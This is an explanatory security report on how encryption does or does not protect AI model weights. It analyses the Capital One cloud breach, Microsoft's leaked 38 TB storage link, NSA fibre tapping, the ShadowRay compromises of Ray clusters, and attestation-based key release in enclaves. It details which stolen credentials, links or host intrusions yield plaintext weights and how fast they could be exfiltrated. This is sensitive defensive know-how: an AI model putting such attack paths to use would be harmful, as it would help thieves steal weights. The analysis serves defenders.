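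The bank later paid an $80 million penalty to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), without admitting or denying the findings. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) criticises how the bank assessed the risks of moving to the cloud, its network and data-loss controls, and its handling of alerts, but the findings don't mention encryption.

### What Thompson took

The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Capital One (2019). Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported income. The stolen data also included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers.

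Other published figures count different things. The criminal complaint, filed on the day of the bank's announcement, gives early counts of 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 account numbers. In 2021 the bank found about 4,700 more Social Security numbers in the stolen files, and a notice in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* then listed a total of 198,419 "impacted customers". That total apparently covers only people whose Social Security or account numbers Thompson took, not everyone whose application she copied.

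Capital One said that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". It didn't say which kind of encryption it used, but two common arrangements would fit. If S3 managed the keys, permission to read the files was enough. If the bank managed its own keys in a KMS, the firewall role must also have had permission to use them. Thompson wouldn't have needed to see a key in either case.

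Tokenisation did protect some of the data. The bank had tokenised some fields, mainly Social Security and account numbers, replacing each number with a cryptographically generated substitute. Reversing this took a different method and different keys than decryption did, and the bank said that the tokenised data stayed protected. As a result, more than 99% of its customers' Social Security numbers were safe. The 140,000 that Thompson got were presumably in files where the bank had not tokenised them, and it took the bank a year and a half to find the last few thousand.

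Tokenising doesn't work well for model weights. Most of a bank's systems can work with a substitute for a Social Security number, so few of them need the keys to recover the real number. A model needs its real weights to run, so every compute host that loads them would need the keys.

### Who can get plaintext from a storage service

With provider-managed keys, the cloud company creates and stores the keys, and uses them for anyone with permission to read the file. With customer-managed keys, the customer creates a master key in the KMS and writes the policy on who may use it. Whether customer-managed keys are safer against a stolen login depends on whose permission the service checks.

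On AWS, downloading a file under a customer-managed key takes two permissions, one to read the file and one to decrypt with the key, as AWS explains. S3 checks for both before it decrypts the file. If *R* is the set of users and roles that can read the file and *D* is the set that can use the key, the set that can get plaintext is

$$P = R \cap D$$

Suppose 40 roles can read the bucket that holds the trillion-parameter model, but the policy on the customer-managed key lets only the five roles that load the model onto compute hosts decrypt it. A thief who steals a login for one of the other 35 roles gets an error message. With provider-managed keys, there is no separate decryption permission to check, so a stolen login for any of the 40 roles works. Any of them would also work if an engineer gave all 40 roles permission to use the customer-managed key to stop the error messages.

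Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption* describes a different arrangement for Azure, its cloud service. The customer gives the decryption right to an identity attached to the storage account, and the account unwraps the key whenever it handles a read, so the person making the request needs no permission on the key. A customer-managed key on Azure therefore gives no more protection against a stolen login than a provider-managed one. It does let the customer block all reads by disabling the key.

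With client-side encryption, the storage service can return only ciphertext. The table shows what four attackers could get under each arrangement. In the third row, the right to decrypt applies to whichever key protects the file.

| Attacker | Provider-managed keys | Customer-managed keys | Client-side encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies raw disks or the stored data behind the service | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
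| Has read permission only | Plaintext | AWS: an error; Azure: plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Has read permission and a decryption right | Plaintext (read permission is enough) | Plaintext | Ciphertext, which they can then decrypt |
| Administers the KMS but can't read the files | Nothing | No file, but can grant the decryption right | No file, but can grant the decryption right if the KMS holds the key |

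The top row applies to an attacker who only copies what is stored. Someone who controls the running storage software, such as an intruder or one of the provider's administrators, could capture files as the software decrypts them for other people. Client-side encryption would still protect the files from that attacker, but neither server-side arrangement would.

The KMS administrator in the bottom row can't steal the model alone, but needs only one accomplice who can read the bucket. If one cloud administrator holds both powers, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, that person can steal the model without help. A KMS administrator can also stop the developer from reading its own weights by disabling or deleting the key.

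A second layer of server-side encryption doesn't change the entries in the table. AWS offers a dual-layer option that encrypts each file twice under different keys, partly for customers whose compliance rules require several layers. S3 removes both layers before it returns the file for an authorised request.

### What the firewall role means for weights

Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30, according to the Ninth Circuit. She downloaded files where the credentials permitted it, so narrow permissions probably protected some of the other organisations, although she may not have tried all the credentials.

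A developer can limit a firewall's role in the same way, since a firewall has no reason to load a model. On AWS, if someone carelessly lets the firewall role read every bucket, a customer-managed key whose policy leaves the role out will still block the download.

A server that runs the model needs a role with both permissions. If a flaw like Capital One's exposed that role's credentials, the thief could get the plaintext under any of the three arrangements, provided the storage service and the KMS accept the credentials from an outside machine. With client-side encryption, the thief would only have to also request the data key from the KMS and decrypt the file on their own machine.

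Thompson also used some victims' credentials to start new servers in their accounts and mine cryptocurrency at their expense. That kind of access could be even more valuable to someone stealing weights, because a role that can start servers with accelerators would let the thief run the stolen model on the developer's account, at least until the developer noticed the charges.

One cost-saving feature makes the KMS's logs less useful for working out what a thief decrypted. S3 normally includes the file's identifier in each request to the KMS, which logs it. Customers can cut the cost of these requests by up to 99% by letting S3 temporarily reuse a key for the whole bucket. The log then identifies only the bucket, so the developer would need S3's own access logs to find out which checkpoint the thief took.

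### Microsoft's 38 TB link

A thief may not need a login. In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub for downloading some image-recognition models from Azure. The cloud-security company Wiz discovered in June 2023 that the link accidentally gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Microsoft (2023) said that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

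The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that grants its holder specified access to Azure storage. Whoever creates the token chooses which files it covers, whether the holder can change them and when it expires. This one allowed the holder to read, overwrite and delete everything in the account. It expired in October 2021, and the next day someone extended it to 2051. Anyone who found the GitHub page could have used the token for almost three years, although neither company reported that any outsider except Wiz had used it.

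Wiz puts much of the blame on the design of these tokens. A user's own computer creates and signs each token, and Azure keeps no record of it, so the account looked private to an administrator. Cancelling one token means replacing the account key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Microsoft found no vulnerability in Azure and compared the token to any other secret that needs careful handling. Microsoft's own scanner had spotted the link on GitHub, but the system wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

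The 38 TB was almost certainly encrypted at rest. Azure encrypts every storage account and customers can't turn this off, according to Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features*. The encryption didn't protect the data because Azure decrypts it for anyone with a valid link. A customer-managed key wouldn't have helped either, since the storage account would have unwrapped it for the link's holder.

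Two other arrangements would have kept the private files unreadable. With client-side encryption, the link would have returned ciphertext. With customer-provided keys, which Azure also supports, the client sends the key with each request and Azure discards it after use. Microsoft explains that a request without the key fails, so the link alone would have returned an error. S3 has a similar option, but it has been off by default for new buckets since April 2026. The storage software still briefly holds the key and the plaintext, so customer-provided keys protect less than client-side encryption against someone who controls that software.

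Either arrangement would have worked only if the key was not in the same account as the encrypted files. The exposed backups contained secret keys from two workstations, and a researcher who encrypted files on one of those machines might well have left the key there. Anyone with the link could then have downloaded both the encrypted files and the backup containing their key.

This case is closer to model weights than Capital One's because the researchers were sharing models. The account's 38 TB of private files took up as much space as 19 copies of the trillion-parameter model, and the link would have returned any weights in the account as plaintext unless they had their own protection. Wiz recommends a dedicated account for files meant for outsiders. Microsoft recommends links that grant as little access as possible and expire within an hour. A thief could still copy the 2 TB model in an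 hour at about 560 MB per second, which is too fast for most home connections but possible for a rented cloud server.

Encryption at rest also doesn't stop someone with write access from overwriting files. The models on the account were in a format that can run code when opened, and Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have planted malicious code in them for other researchers to download. Azure would have encrypted the altered files on its drives and decrypted them for anyone who downloaded them, just as it did with the originals.

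### What "encrypted at rest" leaves out

Capital One and Microsoft could both have said truthfully that their data was encrypted at rest. Customers now can't switch off this encryption for new files on S3 or for everything on Azure. It is meant to protect against someone who copies the stored data without going through the service, a distinction that card-industry rules also draw for disk encryption. A developer that wants credit for encrypting its weights would have to say who can use the key and where decryption happens, because these determine whether a stolen login or a leaked link returns plaintext.

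Protection can also differ from one checkpoint to the next. S3's automatic encryption covers only files uploaded since it began in 2023, and AWS's *Default encryption FAQ* tells customers to make encrypted copies of older unencrypted files themselves. Switching a bucket to KMS keys also leaves existing files unchanged, according to AWS. If a developer switched last month, a strict key policy may protect its newest model, but anyone with a login that can read the bucket can still get last year's model in plaintext.

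## Intercepted network links, and the tapping of Google's fibre

Thompson had to request files from Amazon's storage service, which logged her requests. Someone who taps a cable copies the traffic without making any requests that could be logged. Encryption in transit is meant to stop this kind of theft. In 2013, leaked documents showed that two intelligence agencies had been reading Google's and Yahoo's traffic on cables where the companies hadn't encrypted it.

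### MUSCULAR

On 30 October 2013, the Washington Post described MUSCULAR, a programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The article, *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013), drew on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The agencies copied entire data streams from the fibre-optic cables that linked Google's data centres to each other, and did the same to Yahoo's. The article didn't give the locations of the taps. *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the NSA collected the data on its way to servers outside the United States. An NSA document from January 2013 mentioned around 181 million records, according to *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (DW, 2013).

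An NSA slide included a sketch of a Google front-end server between the public internet and Google's internal network. A note marked the server as the place where SSL, the forerunner of TLS, was "added and removed". Encryption protected a user's email between their browser and that server, but Google's data centres then copied the email among themselves in plaintext, over fibre that the company treated as part of its own premises. The agencies therefore did not need to break any encryption to read it.

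Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged at the lengths to which the government seems to have gone", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). Google had already sped up a project to encrypt these links after Snowden's first disclosures that summer. In March 2014 it announced that it was encrypting all Gmail messages moving between its data centres. Yahoo promised the same for its own traffic in November 2013, and its security chief, Alex Stamos, announced in April 2014 that it had finished the work.

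A tap like this would be even more useful for stealing model weights than for reading email. A 400-gigabit-per-second line carries all 2 TB of the trillion-parameter model in 40 seconds. The developer's logs would show only the transfer it had ordered, and a cap on how much data may leave the building wouldn't help if the developer had approved that transfer.

### What encryption hides on a link and what it leaves visible

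An eavesdropper on an encrypted link gets only ciphertext, but can still see when data moves, how much moves and usually which machines are communicating. TLS barely changes the volume. It splits data into records of up to 16,384 bytes and adds 22 bytes to each, so 2 TB of weights grows by about 2.7 GB.

The eavesdropper could therefore tell that something the size of a large model had crossed the link, but not how many parameters it had, because 2 TB could hold one trillion parameters at two bytes each or four trillion at four bits each. Regular transfers of the same size suggest a training run saving checkpoints. If a file of that size then goes to a dozen sites that serve customers, a launch is probably close. A competitor might pay for this information, but it doesn't help anyone run the model.

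An operator can hide the traffic pattern by sending meaningless data whenever the line is idle. Some optical equipment already does this, because it encrypts a signal that always runs at full rate.

An attacker who can alter traffic might also try to pose as the storage server, so that the compute host sets up an encrypted connection with the attacker's machine. TLS prevents this with certificates and digital signatures, which let the host verify the server's identity. A secure link therefore needs unforgeable signatures as well as a key exchange that eavesdroppers can't break.

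### Four links that weights cross

Amazon, Google and Microsoft now encrypt traffic between sites on their own long-distance networks by default. Much of this encryption, including the common standard MACsec, protects data only between one piece of network equipment and the next, so a router at the edge of each site decrypts everything it receives. An intruder on that router can read the data unless the sending program also encrypted it with TLS. Private lines that customers rent are a weak spot. AWS Direct Connect, which joins a customer's building to Amazon's network, doesn't encrypt traffic unless the customer arranges it. Some developers may trust such a line because nobody else uses it, as Google did with its own lines before 2013.

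TLS normally protects weights travelling from a cloud storage service to a compute host, but it may end earlier than the developer thinks. Many services put a load balancer in front of their servers to share out requests. If TLS ends there, as in the NSA's sketch, the data travels onward in plaintext unless the operator encrypts that link separately. Amazon's S3 also accepts unencrypted requests unless the customer sets a policy to refuse them. Inside a data centre, hosts often load weights from a network file system instead. NFS, the most common kind, sent data in plaintext for decades, and a standard for running it over TLS came out only in 2022. Client-side encryption covers these gaps because only ciphertext then crosses the network.

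In fully sharded training, each accelerator in the cluster stores a slice of the weights and collects the rest from the others, one layer at a time, as it needs them. With a thousand servers, each one receives 99.9% of the model over its network cables in every training step, so an eavesdropper who tapped all the cables of a single server could assemble a nearly complete copy. Other ways of dividing the work leave the weights in place and send only intermediate results, so a tap would yield far less.

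Operators also most often go without encryption on these cluster networks. InfiniBand, a fast network built for such clusters, has traditionally had no encryption of its own. On Ethernet, operators can use MACsec or have the servers' network cards encrypt the traffic, but they often don't, because any delay leaves expensive accelerators idle and the cables never leave the building. With MACsec, each switch still handles plaintext. If the network cards encrypt the traffic instead, the switches handle only ciphertext, but the data is readable again once it reaches the server's memory.

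Accelerators in the same server or rack exchange data over dedicated connections such as Nvidia's NVLink. On the H100, this traffic is in plaintext. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt it in confidential-computing mode, with the chips themselves encrypting and decrypting the data. To tap such a link, a thief needs access to the hardware while it is running. During ordinary inference, the thief would mostly see intermediate results, because each accelerator keeps its own part of the weights. But some loading systems pass weights between accelerators to avoid reading them from storage twice.

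The machines at each end of an encrypted link have the plaintext or the key to it, no matter how many of these links a developer encrypts. If the NSA had controlled Google's front-end servers, it could have read the traffic there even with the fibre encrypted. Thompson's downloads from Capital One almost certainly crossed the internet under TLS, which protected them from everyone except Amazon and Thompson, whose computer was one of the endpoints. An intruder with access to a compute host's memory is also at an endpoint, so link encryption shouldn't count as a defence against them.

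### The SL5 Standard's rules for links

The strictest published proposals for these links come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit. SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements with long lead times, such as those for buildings and hardware. The acknowledgements include Eric Grosse, a former Google vice-president for security engineering, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director.

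The draft requires accelerators that work on the most sensitive models to encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip connections, including NVLink. This protects the data from someone tapping the connection but not from the host, so the draft also requires data to stay encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products do not meet the draft's hardware requirements and that their makers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

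Between buildings, traffic must pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Call the keys *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. What travels on the cable is then

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}(k_2, \mathrm{Enc}(k_1, W))$$

and an eavesdropper needs both keys to recover the weights *W*. If each product had a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a hundred. Using different suppliers makes independence more plausible, since two companies are less likely to make the same mistake in their firmware or key handling. But both products may rely on the same mathematics. If they agree their keys with the same public-key algorithm and someone breaks that algorithm, both layers fail together.

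US government rules for secure rooms require protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also require it for encrypted traffic that comes from the enclaves holding the weights and leaves the secure area. They forbid direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Transfers too large for an enclave's output-rate limit must travel on encrypted drives.

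They leave open whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against states, even with several certified encryptors in a row. The answer matters to developers that want to train one model across several data centres, because the draft's reliance on drives could make this impractical. They speculate that sites could exchange their training updates by drive once a day. A 2 TB update would average only 23 MB per second, but each site would have to work for a whole day without the others' updates. Using drives would also replace the risk of a tapped cable with the risk of a lost drive, though a drive is easier to protect if its key travels separately.

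### Recording now to decrypt later

An eavesdropper who can't read encrypted traffic today can keep it and wait for a better attack. NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already doing this. The later attack would probably target the step in which two machines agree on a session key.

In the method most TLS connections have used, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, both machines start from the same public point *G* on a curve. The compute host picks a secret number *a* and sends *A* = *aG*. The storage server picks a secret number *b* and sends *B* = *bG*. Each multiplies what it received by its own secret, and both get the same result:

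$$K = aB = bA = abG$$

They derive the session key from *K* and encrypt the weights with AES. *A* and *B* cross the cable unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can store them with the 2 TB of ciphertext. Anyone who later works out *a* from *A* can compute *K* and decrypt the recording without access to either machine. On the usual 256-bit curves, the best publicly known method for finding *a* with an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A sufficiently large quantum computer would need far fewer.

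AES does not have this weakness. The best general quantum method reduces the work of guessing a 256-bit key from 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, and the steps have to run one after another. At a trillion steps per second, that would take around 10<sup>19</sup> years. A quantum computer would be little help to someone who steals an encrypted checkpoint from storage, because the data key and master key are normally both symmetric.

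An eavesdropper can get around this by also recording the connection that carries the data key. With client-side encryption, the host fetches the encrypted weights from storage and the data key from the KMS, usually both over TLS. Someone with both recordings could later break the key exchange on each, remove the TLS layer and decrypt the weights with the data key. A developer upgrading its links should therefore not leave the KMS connection until last, even though it carries little data.

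Storage limits what an eavesdropper can keep. A full 400-gigabit line carries about 1.6 million terabytes in a year, so even an intelligence agency would want to be selective. Modern TLS also uses new secrets for each connection, so the eavesdropper has to break each key exchange separately. The eavesdropper can use the visible size of a transfer to decide what to keep, and a 2 TB burst between a developer's sites is an obvious choice.

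### The warnings of November and December 2026

The planned defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. The US standards include ML-KEM, which replaces current key exchange methods, and ML-DSA, which replaces current signature methods. Both are based on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

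On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected. At the sizes used in the standards, though, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

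CIRG expects others to improve the attack but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the transition.

The warnings about cryptography already in use may matter more for recorded weights. On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not name the companies or the algorithms. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and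 expected exploitation to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals.

Valsorda, a cryptography engineer outside the NSA, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most older TLS connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The NSA advised organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but did not list RSA, an older public-key method. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no leap in quantum hardware. Bellovin interprets the advisory similarly.

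This reading is plausible, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. In the advisory, the NSA asks for algorithms missing from its approved suites, and the older of those suites left out the 256-bit curves years ago, so the NSA might have written much the same list without a new attack on those curves. People who have been briefed haven't settled the question. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been told of something serious and advised people to assume that it affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Prince's warning is broader than Valsorda's conclusion.

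None of these accounts suggests that AES is affected. Encrypted checkpoints in storage are therefore safer than recorded transfers, although there is too little public information to rule anything out.

### How long weights stay worth stealing

Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. Model weights lose most of their commercial value much sooner, as competitors release better models. Suppose they stay worth stealing for *x* years after a transfer, the developer takes *y* years to upgrade the link, and an eavesdropper needs *z* years to break the old key exchange. Recording pays off for at least some transfers if

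$$z < x + y$$

Britain wants organisations to upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. A developer that took until then would have a *y* of about four years. If *x* is two years, its last exposed transfer would stop being worth reading around the end of 2032, so a quantum computer that arrived in 2040 would be too late to matter. But an attack that a rich state could run on ordinary computers in 2027 would expose every recorded transfer from the previous two years, and each new one until the upgrade. If the unpublished discovery is such an attack, the argument that weights will be obsolete before anyone can decrypt them no longer holds.

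The value of *x* depends on what the thief wants. A state trying to catch up in AI research would get little from a three-year-old model. Someone who wants help building a weapon may care only whether the model is good enough to help, and its abilities don't fade with age. Even then, the recording adds little danger if equally capable models are free to download by the time anyone can decrypt it. Confidential documents that the model memorised in training could stay sensitive after the model stops being useful.

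The burden of upgrading is small compared with these losses. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Valsorda recommends starting with hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. CIRG also favours hybrids and advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support. A larger key exchange adds negligible overhead to a 2 TB transfer. Signatures matter too, since someone who can forge them could impersonate a storage server or a compute host, but that attack works only during the connection, not on an old recording.

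The NSA warns that algorithms built into devices to check their firmware may be impossible to update after purchase. A developer who orders encryptors or accelerators now for use in 2029 could therefore end up with hardware that relies on a broken algorithm.

A developer with only a few sites can also generate a random 256-bit key, have couriers deliver it to the encryptors at both ends, and mix it into every session key, though this would be impractical for the public web. An eavesdropper who later solves the public-key part of a recorded connection would still lack the couriered key. This doesn't protect transfers that someone has already recorded, and it makes the encryptors, and the people who load keys into them, more valuable targets.

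## Compromised compute hosts, and the ShadowRay attacks

Link encryption ends at the compute host, which ordinarily holds the weights in plaintext for as long as the model runs. An intruder who takes over the host can read anything the host can. Between 2023 and 2025, attackers took over large numbers of machines running AI software, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. The published reports don't show that the attackers stole a model, but some of the machines held models they could have copied.

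### A flaw that the developer disputed

Ray is an open-source program that spreads a job over many machines, so companies can train and run models too large for one machine. In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth was that Ray ran any program it received through its control interface without requiring a login, so anyone who could reach that interface over the network could control the machines. Anyscale replied that Ray is meant to run programs, and that the company instructs users in the documentation to keep Ray on a closed network.

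Some users didn't. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes ready-made setup files that could expose the interface to the internet by default. Many security scanners also don't report flaws that a developer disputes, so affected companies may have had no warning. Oligo, which sells software for monitoring running programs, disclosed the attacks in March 2024 and named the flaw ShadowRay.

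Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, and estimated that the hardware the attackers might have controlled was worth almost $1 billion. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected and dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The start date is uncertain because Oligo inferred it from the history of an internet address connected with the earliest mining program it found, which dates from 21 February 2024.

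Oligo describes a "trove" of leaked information but gives much less evidence that intruders copied it. Job histories on the machines recorded intruders reading out password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief can try to guess offline. Oligo also found database passwords, private login keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack accounts, and explained what an attacker could do with them. It likewise says an intruder could have stolen a model or tampered with its training, but it doesn't show that anyone did either.

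### The 2025 campaign

In November 2025, Oligo's researchers reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) that a new group was using the same flaw. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some of these servers were decoys set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised.

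One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, find more victims and flood websites with traffic. They also stole database passwords from at least one victim, which gave them full control of a live application's database.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found companies' own models, including weight files, on some machines. One server was connected to a network drive holding a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. The researchers say the attackers could have stolen this material, but report no sign that they did.

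This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Oligo mostly examined other companies' machines from outside, and an intruder with full control can delete records. The attackers also hid some of their activity. On one cluster, a mining program was apparently using about 24 GB of accelerator memory while Ray's dashboard showed the accelerators as idle. A developer who relies on a compromised host's own reports could also miss the copying of a model.

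Oligo doesn't name any frontier developer among the victims, and a company with a trillion-parameter model probably wouldn't leave Ray open to the internet. But such a company can't completely isolate its model-serving software, because customers' requests have to reach it. In early 2026, the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-22778) that could let an attacker take over a server by sending it a malicious video through the same route as customers' requests. The flaw affected only servers whose models accept video.

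### Why encryption doesn't stop an intruder on the host

An intruder who takes over one of the four servers that run the example model finds a quarter of the weights unencrypted in memory. If the server's encrypted drive holds a complete copy, the operating system decrypts it for any program with permission to read the file. The same is true of a network drive like the one with the 240 GB archive, because the intruder's requests look the same to the file server as the host's own.

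If the intruder can't reach a complete copy of the weights, they can use the host's own role and permission to decrypt to get the rest. The KMS would log a request for the data key, but the host makes an identical request whenever it restarts. Copying the plaintext already in memory leaves no entry in the KMS log.

The thief can then send the weights out over a TLS connection, whose encryption prevents the developer's network monitors from reading what is leaving. The miners that Lumelsky and Elbaz found also used TLS, which made their traffic look like ordinary web browsing. Some companies decrypt outgoing connections to inspect them, but a thief can get around this by first encrypting the file with their own key.

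Encryption can still limit the loss to what the host can decrypt. A server that runs last year's model doesn't need permission to decrypt this year's. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest also keeping the KMS offline except when an approved service has to load weights. An intruder who broke into one server between loadings would then get only the quarter of the model in that server's memory, unless the server had cached a complete copy. But the other three servers probably run the same software, so the intruder may be able to use the same flaw to break into them too.

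### How quickly a model can leave

If a file has *S* bytes and the connection carries *R* bits per second, sending it takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{R}$$

Sending the 2 TB model (1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits) over a 100-gigabit-per-second network connection, which is common for servers, takes 160 seconds. The thief could also use the host's own accelerators to round the weights to four bits first, which cuts the transfer to 40 seconds.

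| Speed of the connection | 2 TB model | 0.5 TB version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |

Real transfers are slower because the slowest stage limits the speed. That stage could be the drive the weights are read from, the data centre's internet connection (which the thief shares with every customer), or the machine receiving the file. The top row is more realistic for a copy to another server in the same building than for one across the world.

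A thief with more time doesn't need those speeds. Lumelsky and Elbaz found one remote-control session that had stayed open for 22 hours, long enough for a connection averaging about 200 megabits per second to carry the whole 2 TB, or for one averaging 50 megabits to carry the four-bit version. Capital One took almost four months to learn of its theft, but a developer may have only hours to notice one unless something outside the host slows the traffic, such as an output-rate limit.

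### Releasing the key only to approved code

Confidential computing is the main defense against this problem. The developer runs the model in a hardware-protected area, or enclave, and the KMS gives the data key to the enclave but not to the rest of the host. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, developed a design for this with Anthropic.

The developer first writes a program that loads and runs the model, and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer then enters this approved hash in the KMS's policy. The weights stay in storage as ciphertext *C*. When the host starts the enclave, the following happens:

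1. The hardware computes the hash *h* of the software it has loaded into the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys: a public key *p*, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key *s*, which decrypts it and never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs *h* and *p* together with a secret attestation key *a*. The signed report is the attestation.
4. The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that *h* matches the approved hash. If both checks pass, it encrypts the data key *d* with *p* and sends it back.
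5. The enclave decrypts the data key and then the weights.

In symbols, the attestation *Q* and the KMS's reply *r* are

$$Q = \mathrm{Sign}(a, (h, p)), \qquad r = \mathrm{Enc}(p, d)$$

and the enclave computes

$$d = \mathrm{Dec}(s, r), \qquad W = \mathrm{Dec}(d, C)$$

The host carries all these messages but can't use them, because it doesn't have *s*. It also can't replace *p* with its own public key, because that would invalidate the signature.

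Bartock and colleagues built a working version that runs an encrypted model on sample health data, using a Microsoft cloud server with an Intel processor. A key broker checks the attestation against its policy. If the check succeeds, a separate KMS applies its own policy before releasing the key. In the draft, they claim only that the key stays inside the enclave "under normal operation", on a machine that has current security updates and has passed attestation.

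The arrangement also depends on who controls the KMS. With the cloud provider's KMS, anyone who can edit the policy can remove the attestation requirement. Running the KMS on the developer's own hardware avoids that, but the developer then has to protect the keys and verify attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. The KMS can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it, but many current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the KMS might have to keep running indefinitely to avoid losing its keys.

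### Which attackers this excludes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. If the hardware works as designed, this attacker gets only ciphertext. The design therefore protects the weights from an intruder who has broken into another program on the host and gained full administrative control, and from a remote cloud administrator, although either can still switch the machine off.

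An enclave doesn't protect the weights from someone who gets inside it. Suppose a victim of ShadowRay had run Ray in an enclave, with the control interface still open to the internet. The attestation would have been correct, because the software was the version the victim had approved. The intruder's program would then have run inside the enclave, beside the model. The vLLM flaw could have had the same effect if the serving program was in the enclave, because the attack arrived as an ordinary request after the software had started.

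To benefit from confidential computing, a developer therefore has to keep the enclave small and limit its connections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a generic program that does little except load and run models, so it rarely needs changing. Even this program relies on a lot of third-party code, such as Linux and the machine-learning library PyTorch, and a serious flaw in any of it can expose the weights.

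### Approved code that leaks the weights

Attestation identifies the code that is running, but it can't show that the code is safe. For example, an engineer might add a feature that helps diagnose crashes by saving the enclave's memory to ordinary storage. If a reviewer misses the problem and adds the new version's hash to the KMS's policy, every later crash will write plaintext weights outside the enclave, even though every signature is valid and the KMS releases the key according to its policy.

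Reviewing the source code helps to prevent this, but an attacker who controls the system that builds the program could insert code that isn't in the source, and the review would miss it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties independently build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical.

The policy also has to refuse old versions with known flaws. If a developer fixes a flaw but leaves the earlier version's hash in the policy, an attacker who controls the host can start that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw. The policy has to refuse enclaves in debug mode as well, because outsiders can inspect their memory.

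Restricting the enclave to approved operations may not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could extract the weights by combining authorised operations that are each harmless on their own. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. One proposed solution is to allow only larger, fixed blocks of operations that have been checked both individually and in combination, but this would make the software harder to write.

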